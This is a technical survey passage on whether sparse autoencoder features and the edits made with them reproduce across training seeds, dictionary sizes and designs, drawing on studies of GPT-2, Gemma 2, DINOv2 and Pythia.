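In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Many features reappeared in nearly all of them, while a smaller group almost never did. The test for a counterpart was more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions.

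Removing the unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The comparison used fewer stable features because they are active more often. The unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88 per cent accuracy from the explanations alone, so an editor can get some indication of whether a feature is unstable by reading its explanation.

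Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same part of activation space in every dictionary. For example, one dictionary might describe a plane by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another by (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Zeroing both features removes everything in the plane with either dictionary, but zeroing just one has a different effect in each. Edits to whole groups may therefore be more reproducible than edits to single features, though Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test this.

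### Comparing the edits themselves

Two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs, so similar directions don't guarantee similar edits. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects directly in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner from a dictionary with another seed, and recorded how each removal changed the encoder's output on 500 images. The edits counted as the same if

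(squared size of the difference between the two changes) / (squared size of the original change) ≤ 0.25

A partner that has exactly half the original effect just passes. Li trained five dictionaries for each setting and tested 128 features from each:

| Encoder and layer | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Same edit in one other dictionary | Same edit in all four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
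| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

The encoder, layer, dictionary size and number of active features all vary here, so the table can't show which of them matters most. Li also trained each dictionary on only 4,000 images, and more data might raise the percentages.

At the edited layer, before the rest of the network runs, the same ratio equals

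1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' code entries across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c is 0.95, ρ is 0.9 and r is 1, the ratio is 0.29, so the pair fails even though the directions nearly coincide. Whatever the value of r, a pair can pass at this layer only if cρ is at least 0.87.

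This comparison at the edited layer wrongly predicted the final result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Anyone with a second dictionary can therefore screen features without running the later layers. This can't fully replace checking the output, because one pair passed at the edited layer and failed at the output on every set of images Li tried.

None of the edits carried over to dictionaries with random directions. This rules out chance agreement, but the control is weak because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never closely resemble a given feature.

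Li also tried to reproduce each edit with a weighted sum of contributions from all the features in the other dictionary. In the setting with the most matches, this raised the number of successes only from 1,790 to 1,852, so the missing features were not simply split among several features in the other dictionary. That dictionary might still cover the same part of activation space, as in GPT-2, but activate its features on different tokens.

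### Splitting and absorption

Some differences between dictionaries follow a pattern. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary *split* "starts with L" into a feature for lower-case l and another for capital L, so removing the concept requires zeroing both. Splitting is fairly easy to detect, because a classifier that uses both features recognises the letter noticeably better than one that uses either alone.

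*Absorption*, the reason why a feature for words starting with S stayed inactive on "short" in an earlier example, is harder to notice. In an invented layer, let the direction (1, 0) mean "starts with S" and let (0, 1) represent everything else about the word "short". The activation for "short" is then (1, 1). For simplicity, let the activation for "snake" be (1, 0). Two dictionaries rebuild both words exactly:

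| | Clean dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "Short" feature | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code of "snake" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Code of "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| "Snake" after zeroing "starts with S" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "Short" after zeroing "starts with S" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the absorbing dictionary, the edit works on "snake" but has no effect on "short". Zeroing the "short" feature too would remove the S along with everything else about the word.

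The cause is the same as in the NMF example with dogs and grass, since "short" occurs only where "starts with S" does. Both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, but the absorbing one has a lower sparsity penalty. The L1 penalty for "short" is 2 in the clean dictionary and 1.41 in the absorbing one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared when one of them could occur only together with another.

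The real example comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a classifier's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on other words, so it adds a similar amount along the classifier's direction.

Removing the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first took the classifier's direction out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. This suggests that an editor who already has a direction for "starts with S" could make a more precise edit by subtracting only the component along that direction instead of zeroing the whole feature.

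Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature has clearly taken over.

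### Dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary may also merge concepts that a smaller one keeps apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. Zeroing "blue" in the small dictionary removes the colour and leaves the shape. Zeroing "blue square" in the large one removes both, so removing only the colour requires replacing that feature with another.

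Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and they tested the last two properties on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

Adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. A feature that improves the reconstruction contains information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it mostly duplicates what was already there. In GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in a dictionary half its size. Adding features of this kind, such as one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve the reconstruction.

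Researchers tested whether features can be broken down by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. This second autoencoder described each direction using an average of about four parts from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein contained parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and many features may therefore also contain something unique to them.

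Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and recommend choosing one to suit the task. For editing concepts, that means choosing a dictionary that has a separate feature for the content to be changed. A small dictionary may be better for removing blue from everything, and a large one for removing only blue squares.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether common tests can tell learned features from largely random ones. They trained ordinary autoencoders and others in which part of the network had to keep its random starting values, or stay close to them. The table shows the results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

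| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions stay close to random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions stay random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions stay random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The random directions in the third row matched the overall spread of the activations. Guessing would score 0.5 on detection. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether an edit changes a city's country but not its language. Making no edit also scores 0.5 on this test.

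Completely random decoder directions therefore edited only slightly better than doing nothing. The result that matched full training, 0.73, came from directions that could still move but had to stay "close" to where they started, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. Within that limit, a feature can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours, which is far higher than two random directions would typically have in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

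This is only part of the explanation, because when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the editing score was still 0.68. One likely reason is that RAVEL learns which features to change and can change many at once. In experiments by Hoang and colleagues, a similar search selected 2,828 features from a TopK dictionary. A large group of features can together produce the right change even if each points only roughly in a useful direction.

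A good score on this test therefore doesn't establish that each feature's label is correct. It also doesn't show that learned features are arbitrary, because the test doesn't evaluate them one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders. The test was even less informative at layer 19, where the fully trained dictionary scored only 0.51.

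Labels are no better at separating the two cases. Features that stayed close to random directions had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that language models with random parameters often yield features with scores similar to those from trained models.

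Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data, where the learned features can be compared directly with the true directions. They mixed 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some occurring much more often than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. A dictionary could therefore give an accurate reconstruction and still lack a feature for a rare concept that someone wants to edit.

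### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized large weights by adding the squared size of the autoencoder's parameters to the training loss. For TopK dictionaries on Pythia 70M, this raised the share of live features that recurred across seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But about 90 per cent of the features died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the dictionary they used for steering, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective size, but they didn't train an ordinary dictionary of that size to check.

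A judge model rated steering as successful in 13.0 per cent of the samples with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. However, Jedryszek and Crook left out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalized dictionary because they had no valid explanation. If steering had failed for all 115, the success rate would have been 8.0 per cent, and most of the gain would have disappeared.

An earlier method, mutual feature regularization, trains several autoencoders in parallel and rewards them for learning similar features. It also restarts any that begin with too many inactive features. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) reported that the method reduced reconstruction error by up to 21 per cent on GPT-2 Small and 6.7 per cent on recordings of brain activity. Lower reconstruction error is not evidence that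 edits become more reproducible.

**Tying features to the data.** In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed *archetypal* dictionaries, which keep each feature within the range of weighted averages of real data points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, tested where the stability comes from. They compared archetypal dictionaries with ordinary TopK dictionaries, some of which started from the same cluster centres instead of random numbers. A lower mismatch means that the features of different runs are more alike:

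| Dictionary | Mismatch, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Mismatch, Pythia 160M | Variance explained, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The archetypal design reduced the mismatch by 44 per cent on DINOv2 and 15 per cent on Pythia, but explained less variance. Sharing only the starting point reduced the mismatch by 84 per cent on DINOv2 and 44 per cent on Pythia, with little loss of accuracy. The stability therefore seems to come mainly from the shared starting point.

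Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear across runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and did about as well on SAEBench, with far fewer unstable features. The further training did make some features less stable again, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction.

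### Agreement and correctness

A feature that appears in independent runs is unlikely to be there by chance, but it could still come from a bias in the training method, which would affect every run. With absorption, for example, two dictionaries could contain the same "short" feature, which also encodes that the word starts with S. Editing the "starts with S" feature would then miss "short" in both.

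Marks and colleagues used artificial data with 512 known features to measure how well agreement between dictionaries indicates that a feature is correct. A feature's similarity to its counterpart in another dictionary correlated at 0.63 with its similarity to a true feature. But about 15 features per dictionary in some runs, and about 5 in others, closely matched a counterpart and resembled no true feature. These features were rarely active, so someone editing concepts could exclude many of them by checking how often each feature is active.

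Agreement between dictionaries is weaker evidence if the method is designed to produce it. Dictionaries that share a starting point or are trained to be similar may agree whether or not their features are correct. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring stability across independent runs before building the pooled dictionary.

Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that a feature is wrong. A rare concept may have a feature in only one training run, and different sets of features can describe the same plane, or the same circle of weekdays, equally accurately. To test a particular edit, it is more useful to make it with independently trained dictionaries and compare the effects on examples where the correct result is known. Those examples need to cover the contexts in which the edit will be used, because a feature's effect can change from one prompt to another.
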